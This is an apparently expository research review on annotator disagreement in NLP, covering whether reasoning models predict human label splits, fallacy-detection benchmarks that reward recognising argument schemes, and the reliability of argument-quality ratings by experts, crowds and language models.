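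They compared three reasoning settings. Conventional models, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers people prefer), either answered at once or first wrote out a short chain of thought. The third setting used the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that a program can check. Each R1 model had a conventional counterpart built on the same base model. There were five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, prompts with and without five worked examples, and two ways of getting a distribution, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 set-ups. (Cost kept the largest models out of six of them.)

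The models were asked either for the percentage directly or ten times for the most likely label, with the share of answers for each label taken as the prediction. On disputed items, asking directly came closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons. This is expected, because a model that correctly estimates that 60% of annotators would call a post hateful should still answer "hateful" all ten times, which counts as a prediction of 100%. Asking ten times was better at identifying the majority label.

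Ni and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, which for a yes-or-no question is the total variation distance. They also calculated p(1 − p), where p is the share, for the model's prediction and for the annotators, and correlated the two. Because p(1 − p) is largest for an even split, the correlation shows whether the model predicts disagreement on the items where people disagree. Each data set had 1,000 random test items and 200 disputed ones, on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority.

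On disputed items, the R1 models won only 18% of comparisons with their counterparts. Chain-of-thought improved the conventional models' estimates in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning trained on verifiable rewards harms the prediction of disagreement, while plain chain-of-thought helps. Averaging their results over the five data sets and five sizes gives the size of these effects (for direct percentages, without worked examples):

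| | Conventional, no reasoning | Conventional, chain-of-thought | R1 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on disputed items (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
| Distance on random items (lower is better) | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Correlation with real disagreement, random items (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.240 |

On disputed items, the R1 models' estimates were 3.5 points further off than those of conventional models with chain-of-thought, but 1.4 points closer than those of conventional models without it. The 18% figure makes the gap look larger because it seems to count a win only when an R1 model beat the better of its counterpart's two results. With worked examples, the R1 models did worse than both alternatives on disputed items (0.264 against 0.238 and 0.243). On random items, they had the best averages on both measures with or without examples, though by small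 margins.

Answering near 50% scores well on the disputed items, as equal guessing did on ChaosNLI. A program that always answered 50% would never miss by more than 17 points, because the minority is always at least a third. The average miss was larger than that in all three settings. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, had a distance of 0.094 on disputed chatbot preferences, better than any of the large models. But its correlation with real disagreement on random items was 0.003, so it had probably learned to answer near the middle.

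The R1 models seem to do the opposite. Ni and colleagues examined 40 hate speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different estimates. V3's estimate was usually closer to an even split. R1 tended to apply the annotation guidelines and assume that everyone else would apply them the same way. For example, it did not count "the left" as a protected group, while V3 considered that people on the left might take offence. Annotators are supposed to follow the guidelines, but R1's approach is a poor way to predict the labels of annotators who read them differently.

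Only the largest pair, R1 and V3, tests reinforcement learning directly, because the four smaller R1 models are "distilled", meaning DeepSeek trained existing models to imitate R1's output. On disputed items without worked examples, the average distance was 0.217 for R1 and 0.214 for V3 with chain-of-thought. With examples, R1 did better, at 0.238 against V3's 0.263. Most of the harm that Ni and colleagues found therefore comes from models that learned long reasoning by imitation.

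### What the written reasoning changes

R1 and V3 differ in more than how much they reason, so Chen and colleagues compared each of seven open reasoning models with itself. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the ChaosNLI labels before and after reasoning. On the MNLI items, five of the seven matched the majority label less often after reasoning, but six moved closer to the human distribution. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while the Jensen–Shannon score improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

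The researchers then inserted one model's written reasoning into another model and recorded the second model's answer, for every pairing. If the text determines the result, all models that read the same text should end up in the same place. An analysis of variance measures how far this is true by dividing the differences between pairings into a part due to the text, a part due to the model reading it, and a remainder. For the MNLI items:

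| | Written reasoning | Model reading it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Distance from the human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Match with the human ranking of labels | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |

The 99.5% mostly reflects how the reasoning ends. When Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning off at 70% of its length, it explained only 18% of the differences in accuracy, and at 90% it explained 65%. They suggest this is because reasoning usually ends by stating a conclusion. If the last line is "so the answer is neutral", a model can choose neutral without following the argument.

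The 8.7% shows that it mattered little which model had written the reasoning, not that reasoning has no effect on the distribution. Nearly all the inserted texts brought the second model closer to the human distribution, but an improvement that every text produces does not show up as a difference between texts.

It is harder to tell how close these models are to human opinion, because Chen and colleagues turned each model's raw scores into probabilities by dividing them by their sum. Scores of 30, 20 and 20 become 43%, 29% and 29%, whereas the usual formula, softmax, would give the first label over 99.9%. The split between text and model also appeared with softmax, but the flatter probabilities are a poor guide to how often a model would give a minority answer.

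### Larger models on disputed videos

Larger models are not always better at predicting disagreement either. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested two families of models that take video and text, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to the 2024 state election in Saxony. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a post was political (α = 0.81) and whether it was about Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was meant as light entertainment (0.55), was intolerant (0.48), or encouraged reflection (0.38).

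The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that larger models do best where people agree but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. The researchers ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share, using mean squared error (the Brier score), where lower is better. On intolerance, one of the three disputed questions, the medium-sized Gemma scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31, while the medium-sized Qwen scored 0.12 and the largest 0.20. But the largest Qwen was the best of its family on the other two disputed questions, and the largest Gemma was no better than the medium-sized one even on the questions where people agreed.

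The medium-sized Qwen may have done well on intolerance because it often answered "no". It missed 28% of the political posts and 44% of those about Saxony, and the same tendency would help on intolerance if annotators considered few posts intolerant. Guessing 50% for every post can't give a squared error above 0.25, but all six models had a higher error than that on light entertainment.

### A contest to predict disagreement

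Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a recurring contest in which teams predict people's labels on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four data sets, which cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and the VariErr inference items. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both.

Opt-ICL, which won both tasks, used a language model trained first on more than 40 data sets with many disagreements and then on the contest data. Its prompts included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. These labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. The top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution.

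Predicting individual annotators' labels was still hard. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of labels wrong, while always giving the most frequent label got 31.6% wrong. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest does not show whether any system could predict the labels of annotators it had not seen.

On the inference items, a small BERT-based system that used annotators' written explanations scored best at predicting label distributions. Those explanations often reveal the label, which makes the task easier. Another system, statistically tied with it, used a language model to generate 128 explanations for each item and measured how much they differed in meaning. Unlike a single long chain of thought, this method uses the variety of the reasons as evidence that people might disagree.

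In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, without training it on the contest data. They generated ten predictions per item, had a second model grade each reasoning step, and kept the prediction with the best-graded steps. This procedure raised the rate of correct answers by 14% on one set of maths problems and 18% on another. It barely changed the results on LeWiDi, where averaging the ten predicted distributions improved them on all four data sets.

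The ten predictions often included a good one. Using the human labels to choose the best would have halved the distance on the irony and inference items, although some of that gain would be luck. The team blames training that concentrates on maths and logic, and notes that the model's reasoning was vaguer on these tasks than on competition maths and about a tenth as long. Another possible reason is that sound steps can lead to either side of a dispute, so grading them does little to show how many people are on each side. The team rejects this, arguing that a step can still advance a prediction well or badly.

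### Lost information or a different skill

Xu and Jurgens describe the evidence on reasoning and disagreement as mixed. It may mean that training for a single right answer removes what a model had learned about how people differ. It may instead mean that predicting how people will split is a different skill from reasoning well, so improving one needn't improve the other.

The R1 family's results on disputed items support the first reading, as does a comparison of 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on questions from 20 surveys and experiments. Where people agreed, tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale, but it made them worse where people were most divided. Part of the change may come from the method, because the researchers took the untuned models'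 distributions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages. Instruction tuning also rewards other things besides verifiable answers.

The R1 models were slightly better at telling which random items people dispute, which suggests that training on verifiable rewards did not remove information about disagreement. Their problem on disputed items seems to be overly extreme estimates, which are easier to fix than missing knowledge.

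More of the findings favour the second reading. Extra reasoning helps a lot in maths, but Hu and colleagues found that letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, while more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's only from 27.8 to 29.0. Ni and colleagues made the smaller R1 models reason longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", and this rarely made a significant difference. Hu and colleagues also found that models' skill at predicting people correlated at 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with their scores in competition maths. With only eight models, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

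Training on people's labels helped more consistently. On hate speech, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on such labels reached a correlation of 0.55 with real disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on 2,000 Reddit comments. A small trained model's uncertainty correlated at 0.47 with the annotators', while GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models reached 0.20 to 0.24. However, the researchers estimated those four models' uncertainty by repeated sampling, and the correlations might have been higher if they had asked the models for percentages.

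A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same items and change only the reward. One copy could be trained with the reinforcement learning method described in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which gives a prediction a higher reward the closer it is to the annotators' distribution. The other copy would be rewarded for matching the majority label. If the second copy became worse at telling which random items people dispute, and not just more extreme in its estimates, that would be good evidence for the first reading.

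## Fallacy detection: good agreement on the wrong question

Labels that are easier to apply can raise agreement without measuring what a team wanted to know. This has happened in research on fallacies, which are arguments that seem sound but aren't. Detecting a fallacy involves deciding whether an argument is faulty and then naming the fault. People agree better on the name than on whether there is a fault, and the usual tests mostly measure naming.

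### Labels that are easier to agree on

In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) used 17 labels for what the writer of a propaganda tweet hopes to achieve, such as shifting blame for the war in Ukraine. Annotators reached a κ of only 0.309 with these labels, compared with 0.594 for an older set of 17 labels for rhetorical devices, such as loaded language. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain the gap. Different tweets in the two test sets could partly explain it. But Stähelin and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed because a writer could plausibly have had several aims at once. On one tweet, two votes went to shifting blame, two to distorting reality and three to delegitimising an opponent.

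Choosing a scheme by κ alone would favor devices, but knowing that a tweet uses loaded language doesn't tell anyone what its writer wanted. The low agreement on intents did not hold the models back much. When models sorted tweets into each scheme's broader groups, the best F1 score, weighted by how common each group is, was 0.685 for intents and 0.661 for devices.

*Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) made fallacies easier to label by supplying templates. In one example, a writer argues that people should avoid advanced courses because a single class hurt the writer's grades. The matching template has slots for the class, the courses in general and the harm, and shows where the writer generalised from one case. Two annotators chose templates for 400 arguments, with an overall α of 0.54. Agreement was highest for false causality (0.65) and lowest for faulty generalisation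 (0.36), where 60% of the disagreements arose because one annotator thought no template fitted.

That α measures agreement only on how each argument goes wrong. Robbani and colleagues took all 400 arguments from a collection of fallacies and told the annotators each one's type, so nobody had to decide whether an argument was faulty.

### Whether there is a fallacy at all

Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) avoided that decision in a different way when they built CoCoLoFa, a data set of 7,706 comments on news articles. They paid crowd workers to write the comments with help from GPT-4, told each worker which of eight fallacies to commit, or to commit none, and used that instruction as the gold label.

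Two experts labelled 237 of the comments without knowing the instructions. Their agreement (κ) was 0.74 for "appeal to worse problems" and 0.68 for "slippery slope", but only 0.28 for "none". Most of their disagreements were over whether a comment contained a fallacy, not which one. One comment argued that "the majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers" because that is what democracy means. Both experts recognised the form of the argument, but one called it a fallacy and the other thought it a fair point about democracy.

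The experts also found 12 comments that were "fallacy-like" but valid, because the worker had used the fallacy's form of argument without making its mistake. Yeh and colleagues decided that checking every comment against critical questions wasn't worth it for so few cases.

A fine-tuned BERT model detected fallacies with an F1 of 0.86 on CoCoLoFa's test set, but its F1 was 0.28 on 500 *New York Times* comments labelled by one of the experts. That expert found one of the eight fallacies in only 18% of the comments the model flagged, and a fallacy of any kind in 45%.

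Discussion between annotators does not always resolve their disagreements. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025) had two experts mark 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts over five rounds, which took about 380 hours. After each round, the experts discussed their differences and corrected errors but kept disagreements that both could defend. After these discussions, their agreement on the location of fallacies was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every round (on γ, a coefficient for overlapping passages). Ramponi and colleagues therefore score models against both experts' labels instead of merging them.

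### The missing test item

Arguing that an old bridge is unsafe because a talk-show host said so is a fallacious appeal to authority. Citing the engineer who inspected the bridge is also an appeal to authority, but it would normally be sound. A model that flags every appeal to authority as a fallacy gets the first argument right and the second wrong, so a test needs arguments like the second to reveal the error.

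Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked for sound arguments that look like fallacies in four benchmarks. Two annotators sorted 183 "no fallacy" items into three groups, initially agreeing on 86.3% of them (κ = 0.74). After discussion, they counted 3 look-alikes, 95 other arguments and 85 texts that weren't arguments.

That κ says very little about the look-alikes. Two annotators who couldn't recognise a single one would get about the same κ just by telling arguments from fragments and off-topic remarks. The better measure here is specific agreement, which covers one label at a time:

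specific agreement = 2a / (2a + d)

Here a is the number of items that both annotators gave the label, and d is the number that only one did. Agreement on the look-alikes was 0.50, so for every look-alike that both annotators marked, there were two that only one of them marked.

The count of three is therefore unreliable, but look-alikes are rare. If all the items that both annotators chose stayed in the final count, a is at most 3 and d at most 6, so at most nine of the 183 items (5%) were candidates. The small sample size is a bigger problem for any single benchmark. CoCoLoFa had one look-alike among 30 items, which is compatible with a true share as high as 17%.

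CoCoLoFa's test set has 798 comments, 317 of them labelled "none". If one in 30 of those 317 resembles a fallacy without being one, there are about 11 such comments. A model that wrongly flagged all of them would lose only 1.4 points of accuracy, even if the labels were perfectly reliable.

### Sound arguments written to order

Because look-alikes were scarce, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write some. For each fallacious comment, it wrote two arguments on the same topic, of similar length and tone. The "matched" argument uses the fallacy's scheme without the flaw, as when the engineer replaces the talk-show host. The "wrong-scheme" argument is also meant to be sound, but uses the scheme of a different fallacy. In the bridge example, it might say that the town must either close the bridge or rebuild it, because repairs have already failed. A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments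 that didn't follow their assigned scheme.

Singh and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, which labels each text as one of the eight fallacies or "none":

| | CoCoLoFa's own "none" comments | Matched arguments | Wrong-scheme arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as any fallacy | 16.6% | 58.9% | 93.5% |
| Labelled as the original comment's fallacy | n/a | about 41% | 0.4% |
| Labelled as the fallacy with the argument's own scheme | n/a | about 41% | 85.9% |

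The rise from 16.6% to 58.9% is probably not due only to the classifier having trouble with Gemini's prose. Gemini wrote both kinds of argument in the second row, but the classifier gave the matched ones the original fallacy's label 40.9 percentage points more often, so it was clearly responding to the scheme.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned which scheme an argument uses and not whether it uses the scheme correctly. The second claim goes too far. Both kinds of argument are supposed to be sound uses of one of the eight schemes, so a classifier that recognised only schemes should label both kinds with their own scheme about equally often. Instead, it did so for 41% of matched arguments and 86% of wrong-scheme arguments. They say the two kinds differ only in scheme, but Gemini's instructions also differed. For matched arguments, it had to remove a particular flaw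 so that a reasonable person would not object. For wrong-scheme arguments, it had to write something that a reader would identify as, say, a slippery slope, and DeepSeek did not check whether the result was sound. The classifier may have flagged fewer matched arguments because it has some ability to detect that a flaw is gone, or because the wrong-scheme arguments were more blatant.

### Language models asked in two ways

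Three language models not trained on these benchmarks labelled the same arguments. With the first prompt, they chose from the eight fallacies and "none". With the second, they answered yes or no to whether each argument contained a fallacy.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" comments flagged, first prompt | 24.1% | 53.9% | 32.5% |
| Matched arguments flagged, first prompt | 37.6% | 66.6% | 33.0% |
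| Extra use of the original fallacy's label on matched arguments, compared with wrong-scheme ones | 31.0 points | 45.6 points | 25.5 points |
| Matched minus "none" comments flagged, yes-or-no prompt | −7.7 points | −33.2 points | −25.6 points |

When given the list of fallacies, all three models responded to the scheme, as the trained classifier had. When asked the yes-or-no question, they flagged the sound look-alikes less often than CoCoLoFa's ordinary "none" comments. Singh and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that raw false-positive rates are unstable. It may also mean that the models judge soundness better when asked about it, and that a list of eight fallacy names leads them to match patterns. Some of the "none" comments may also have been flagged correctly, since a yes-or-no question covers fallacies outside the eight.

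The researchers turned off reasoning for every model and capped answers at 64 tokens. The results are therefore better evidence of how well these models label quickly than of what they can work out.

### Checking the look-alikes

The false-positive rates are valid only if the matched arguments are sound. Three annotators who were not authors of the paper judged 72 of these arguments, and a majority accepted 67 (93.1%). A different panel accepted only 77.5% of 40 wrong-scheme arguments. The classifier flagged 30 (56.6%) of the 53 CoCoLoFa look-alikes that the first panel accepted, so unsound items explain very little of the rise. However, the annotators saw each argument's scheme and critical question, which may have led them to check for one flaw and overlook others.

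CoCoLoFa's definition of appeal to authority, one of the eight fallacy types, would count many of the look-alikes as fallacies. CoCoLoFa defines it as relying on a valid expert's word without other evidence, and gives the example of believing in evolution because Richard Dawkins says it is true. Gemini's instructions for this type were to replace the false expert with a real one and add no more than a minimal credential. Flagging the resulting argument is consistent with the definition behind the classifier's training labels. Still, if this type makes up an eighth of the matched arguments and the classifier flagged all of them, it must have flagged about 53% of the rest.

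The effect also appears in text that people wrote. Singh and colleagues hand-picked 25 likely look-alikes from existing benchmarks, but their annotators confirmed only 10, which suggests that the category is hard to apply even for people searching for examples. The classifier flagged 7 of the 13 look-alikes (these 10 plus the three from the random samples), compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments. Thirteen items are too few for a reliable rate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

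A larger set of look-alikes comes from Touché, a yearly series of argumentation contests. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) uses Reddit comments and includes non-fallacious ones only if their reasoning resembles a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 26.2% of these look-alikes, compared with 16.3% of ordinary non-fallacious Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched arguments that Gemini wrote from Reddit comments. So choosing look-alikes makes the test harder, but much less than having Gemini write them.

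Of the Touché look-alikes that the classifier flagged, it labelled only 15.1% with the fallacy they resembled. The eight types are about equally common there, so guessing would get 12.5%. This counts against the claim that the classifier recognises schemes. Singh and colleagues correctly reply that resembling a fallacy is not the same as answering its critical question, but a scheme recogniser should still detect the resemblance. Either many of the Touché comments don't share a scheme with the fallacy they were matched to, or the classifier recognises schemes much better in Gemini's tidy arguments than in Reddit comments.

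Contestants did fairly well on the look-alikes. In the official results from Touché (2026), the best system that used only the original fields wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments and missed 22% of the fallacies, for a macro-F1 of 0.807. The organisers also supplied versions rewritten with knowledge of the correct answers. In their example, a commenter complains about two unreliable Hondas, and the rewrite adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs". The best score on the rewrites was 0.957, and even a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.884. The rewriting had added words that indicated the answer, so a system could score well without following the argument.

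### Training on pairs

If models rely on the form of an argument because doing so works on their training data, adding sound counterparts to the fallacious arguments should help. Singh (2026), who also worked on the benchmark audit, tried this in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* with 703 pairs of similarly worded arguments, one sound and one fallacious. In one pair, both arguments start with a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The sound version concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player.

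Singh trained one model on CoCoLoFa alone and another on CoCoLoFa plus the pairs, then tested both on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases such as "experts say" that might trigger a false alarm. Adding the pairs cut the share of sound arguments wrongly flagged as fallacious from 64% to 26.7%. This was a single training run on examples that Singh had helped select, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

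On CoCoLoFa's own test set, the two models' F1 scores were 86.2% and 86.6%. Those scores give almost no reason to prefer the model that wrongly flagged 40 of the 150 sound arguments to the one that wrongly flagged 96.

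## Argument quality: rating how good an argument is

An argument can avoid every fallacy and still be weak, so researchers who want to rank arguments, or grade the ones that models write, ask people to rate how good each one is. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combines them into what is now the most widely used taxonomy of argument quality, with three main dimensions, eleven sub-dimensions and a score for overall quality.

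| Main dimension | An argument has it if | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness | it persuades its target audience, or strengthens their agreement | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

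"Local" dimensions are about how the premises support the argument's conclusion, and "global" ones are about what the argument adds to the wider debate. The bridge argument is locally sufficient if cracks and heavy trucks are reason enough to close the bridge. To be globally sufficient, it would also have to answer likely objections, such as longer journeys for ambulances.

### One argument, two fair ratings

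Wachsmuth and colleagues give an example of an argument that seems cogent but may not persuade. The argument is that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and that executing people violates that right. The reasoning seems sound and the wording is clear, but someone upset by a particular murder may reject the first premise or think the argument misses the point.

Raters who agree on an argument's individual qualities can still disagree on its overall quality, which *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) describes as a "subjective weighting" of the other 14 dimensions. Suppose two raters both give an argument 3 out of 3 for cogency, 2 for reasonableness and 1 for effectiveness. If the first gives cogency 70% of the weight, reasonableness 20% and effectiveness 10%, the overall score is 2.6, which rounds to 3. If the second swaps the weights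 for cogency and effectiveness, the score is 1.4, which rounds to 1, the opposite end of the scale, even though both raters followed the guidelines.

However, different weights probably explain little of the disagreement in the data Wachsmuth and colleagues collected. Three of the paper's authors rated 304 arguments from debate websites. Their scores for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.81, so weighting the three differently makes little difference. Some arguments did resemble the death penalty example. By majority score, 23 arguments got the top score of 3 for cogency but only 9 did for effectiveness, so at least 14 were fully cogent without being fully effective.

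More often, the raters disagreed about the dimensions themselves. For example, they gave scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the effectiveness of an argument against plastic water bottles.

### How far the experts agreed

In a pilot study, seven of the authors rated 20 comments using short guidelines. Krippendorff's α was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and replaced a four-point scale with a three-point one before three of them rated the full set. The paper reports α values of 0.26 to 0.51 for this second round, but these are for whichever two raters agreed most on each dimension. With all three raters, the range is 0.17 to 0.45, as Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*

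Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the data by noting that at least two of the three raters agreed on 87.5% to 98% of arguments, depending on the dimension. But at least two of three people picking scores at random from a three-point scale would agree 78% of the time, and more often if they all favoured the same score.

Some of the agreement may also have little to do with reasoning. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple program to predict the experts' average scores. For overall quality, always guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.45 points. Using only measures of length reduced the error to 0.36, slightly better than the 0.37 from using all eight types of feature. Raters who prefer longer texts will agree with one another whatever the quality of the reasoning, although a good argument may also need a certain number of words.

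### Three runs are not three annotators

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested whether language models could do this rating more consistently than people. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now outdated, and recruited 108 students as a second human comparison group. Overall agreement (α) was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students. When the prompt included the experts' definitions, α was 0.73 across three runs of GPT-3.5 and 0.98 across three runs of PaLM 2.

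The students' agreement figure is too high because, when an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. Even without this selection, the human and model figures would measure different things. Three people bring different knowledge and habits to the task, while three runs of a model share the same training and prompt and differ only through random choices made as the model generates its answer. A setting called temperature, here a fairly low 0.3, controls that randomness. Lowering it further would push α towards 1 without improving the model's judgment.

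Running a model three times on the same arguments is like asking one person to rate them three times, so *Rating Roulette* (2025) treats agreement between runs as a measure of the model's consistency with itself. A model that misunderstands cogency will probably misunderstand it the same way on every run. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs simulate different annotators.

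They also compared the models with people, using only arguments to which all three human raters had given the same score. For the experts, this left between 53 and 136 arguments per dimension. PaLM 2 did best on appropriateness and global relevance, where its α with the experts reached 0.71. On cogency, its α with the experts was 0.02, with the same prompt that had produced near-perfect agreement between runs. GPT-3.5's α with the experts on cogency was −0.12, slightly worse than chance.

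Those low figures don't prove that the models ranked the arguments badly, because α counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium scores, while the experts were often harsher. The comparison also uses only unanimous ratings, so it doesn't cover the disputed arguments.

Still, consistency was a poor guide to agreement with the experts. When the researchers asked PaLM 2 to explain its scores, agreement between its runs fell from 0.98 to 0.78, but its agreement with the unanimous experts rose on all three main dimensions and on overall quality. Similarly, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models choose the better of two arguments and found that the smaller ones were more stable across runs but less accurate.

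Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend adding model ratings to human ones to raise agreement. Adding five runs of PaLM 2 to the ratings of three experts raised α from 0.40 to 0.50, but 10 of the resulting 28 pairs of raters compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding a single run, which creates no such pairs, lowered α to 0.37, so PaLM 2 agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

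### What merged ratings lose

Researchers can study how raters differ only if they have each rater's scores, and most data sets do not include them. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed 103 data sets on argument quality. Only 24 provide individual annotations, and the reviewers consider 14 of those suitable for studying different perspectives. The creators of 45 data sets gave no information about the annotators' backgrounds. In three data sets, the creators excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others, which raises agreement.

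Readers can't recover individual ratings from an average. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as 1, 2 and 3. Readers also can't tell whether a low score came from someone who marks everything harshly or from someone who objected to this particular argument. Without individual scores, other researchers can't calculate agreement, build a soft label or compare a model with a rater left out of the average. They could collect new ratings, but those would measure disagreement within a different panel.

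Averages can also make a group look more reliable than its members. In a second study of the 304 arguments, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, collected ten ratings per argument from crowd workers. For most dimensions, the α between the crowd's average and the experts' average was above 0.40, and the researchers concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts. But the 2025 review recalculated agreement between individual raters on the three main dimensions and overall quality:

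| Raters | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Students, with every rating included | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 to 0.14 |

Averaging ten crowd ratings cancels much of the noise, as it did for the raters of spoken English, but averaging five was not enough. Wachsmuth and colleagues split the crowd ratings into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts' average. For cogency, α was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other.

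A merged score also represents only the group that produced it. By the review's calculation, a model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average scores for overall quality would be off by an average of 0.69 points, on a scale from 1 to 3, when tested against the students' averages. Part of this gap may be due to leniency, since the students gave high scores more often.

### Predicting which arguments people will dispute

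If a model could predict where annotators will disagree, a team could spend its extra ratings on those arguments. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement over labels for the values behind an argument. One argument in their data is that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, and another linked it to achievement and personal security.

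The researchers used labels from four annotators for eight common values, and counted a case as disputed if at least one annotator differed from the rest. They compared two methods:

- The inferred method trains a model to predict each annotator's labels and flags a case when the predictions differ. Its F1 scores were between 0.25 and 0.36.
- The direct method trains a model to predict whether the annotators will disagree, without predicting who will say what. Its F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.80, and the best result came from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

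The inferred method scored lower than random guessing, which scored 0.51, but this comparison may be unfair. The researchers balanced disputed and undisputed cases by adding paraphrases, but only for the direct method. Random guessing had an average precision of 0.53, which suggests that its score also comes from balanced data. If a quarter of the cases were disputed, random guessing would get an F1 of only 0.33, about the same as the inferred method.

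Homayounirad and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide which arguments need more annotations. The benefit depends on how common disputes are. Suppose 250 of 1,000 arguments are disputed over some value. The best direct model had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.76. If these figures describe how well it finds disputed cases in balanced data, it would flag 190 of the 250, along with about 109 undisputed arguments. Two extra reviewers for each flagged argument would mean about 600 more labels instead of 2,000. (The paper codes agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, so the 0.76 could instead be the share of undisputed cases that the model recognised.)

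Before relying on this, a team would need a trial set with several independent labels per argument and disputes about as common as they are in practice. It would also need to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged arguments to estimate how many disputes the model misses. The reviewers' backgrounds matter too, because the annotators in this study were all Western and the model's data therefore lacks any disputes that would appear only in a more varied group.

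Some of the flagged cases would be mistakes rather than real differences of opinion. If four annotators each independently made mistakes on 5% of clear cases, at least one would differ from the rest on about 19% of them. As with the inference items, extra labels would resolve most of the mistakes but not the real differences.

A team without data to train such a model could compare the answers of several existing models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different models' answers differed much more on texts that people disagreed about.

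### Whether better guidelines could settle it

Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded from their crowd study that raters need simpler dimensions or stricter guidelines. Some evidence supports stricter guidelines. Agreement among the experts rose after they revised their guidelines, although they also changed the scale, the texts and the number of raters. In a different field, *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) reports that rewriting unclear items on a checklist for judging research papers raised agreement between models and experts. Guidelines could also set the weights, which would settle the dispute between the two raters of the death penalty argument.

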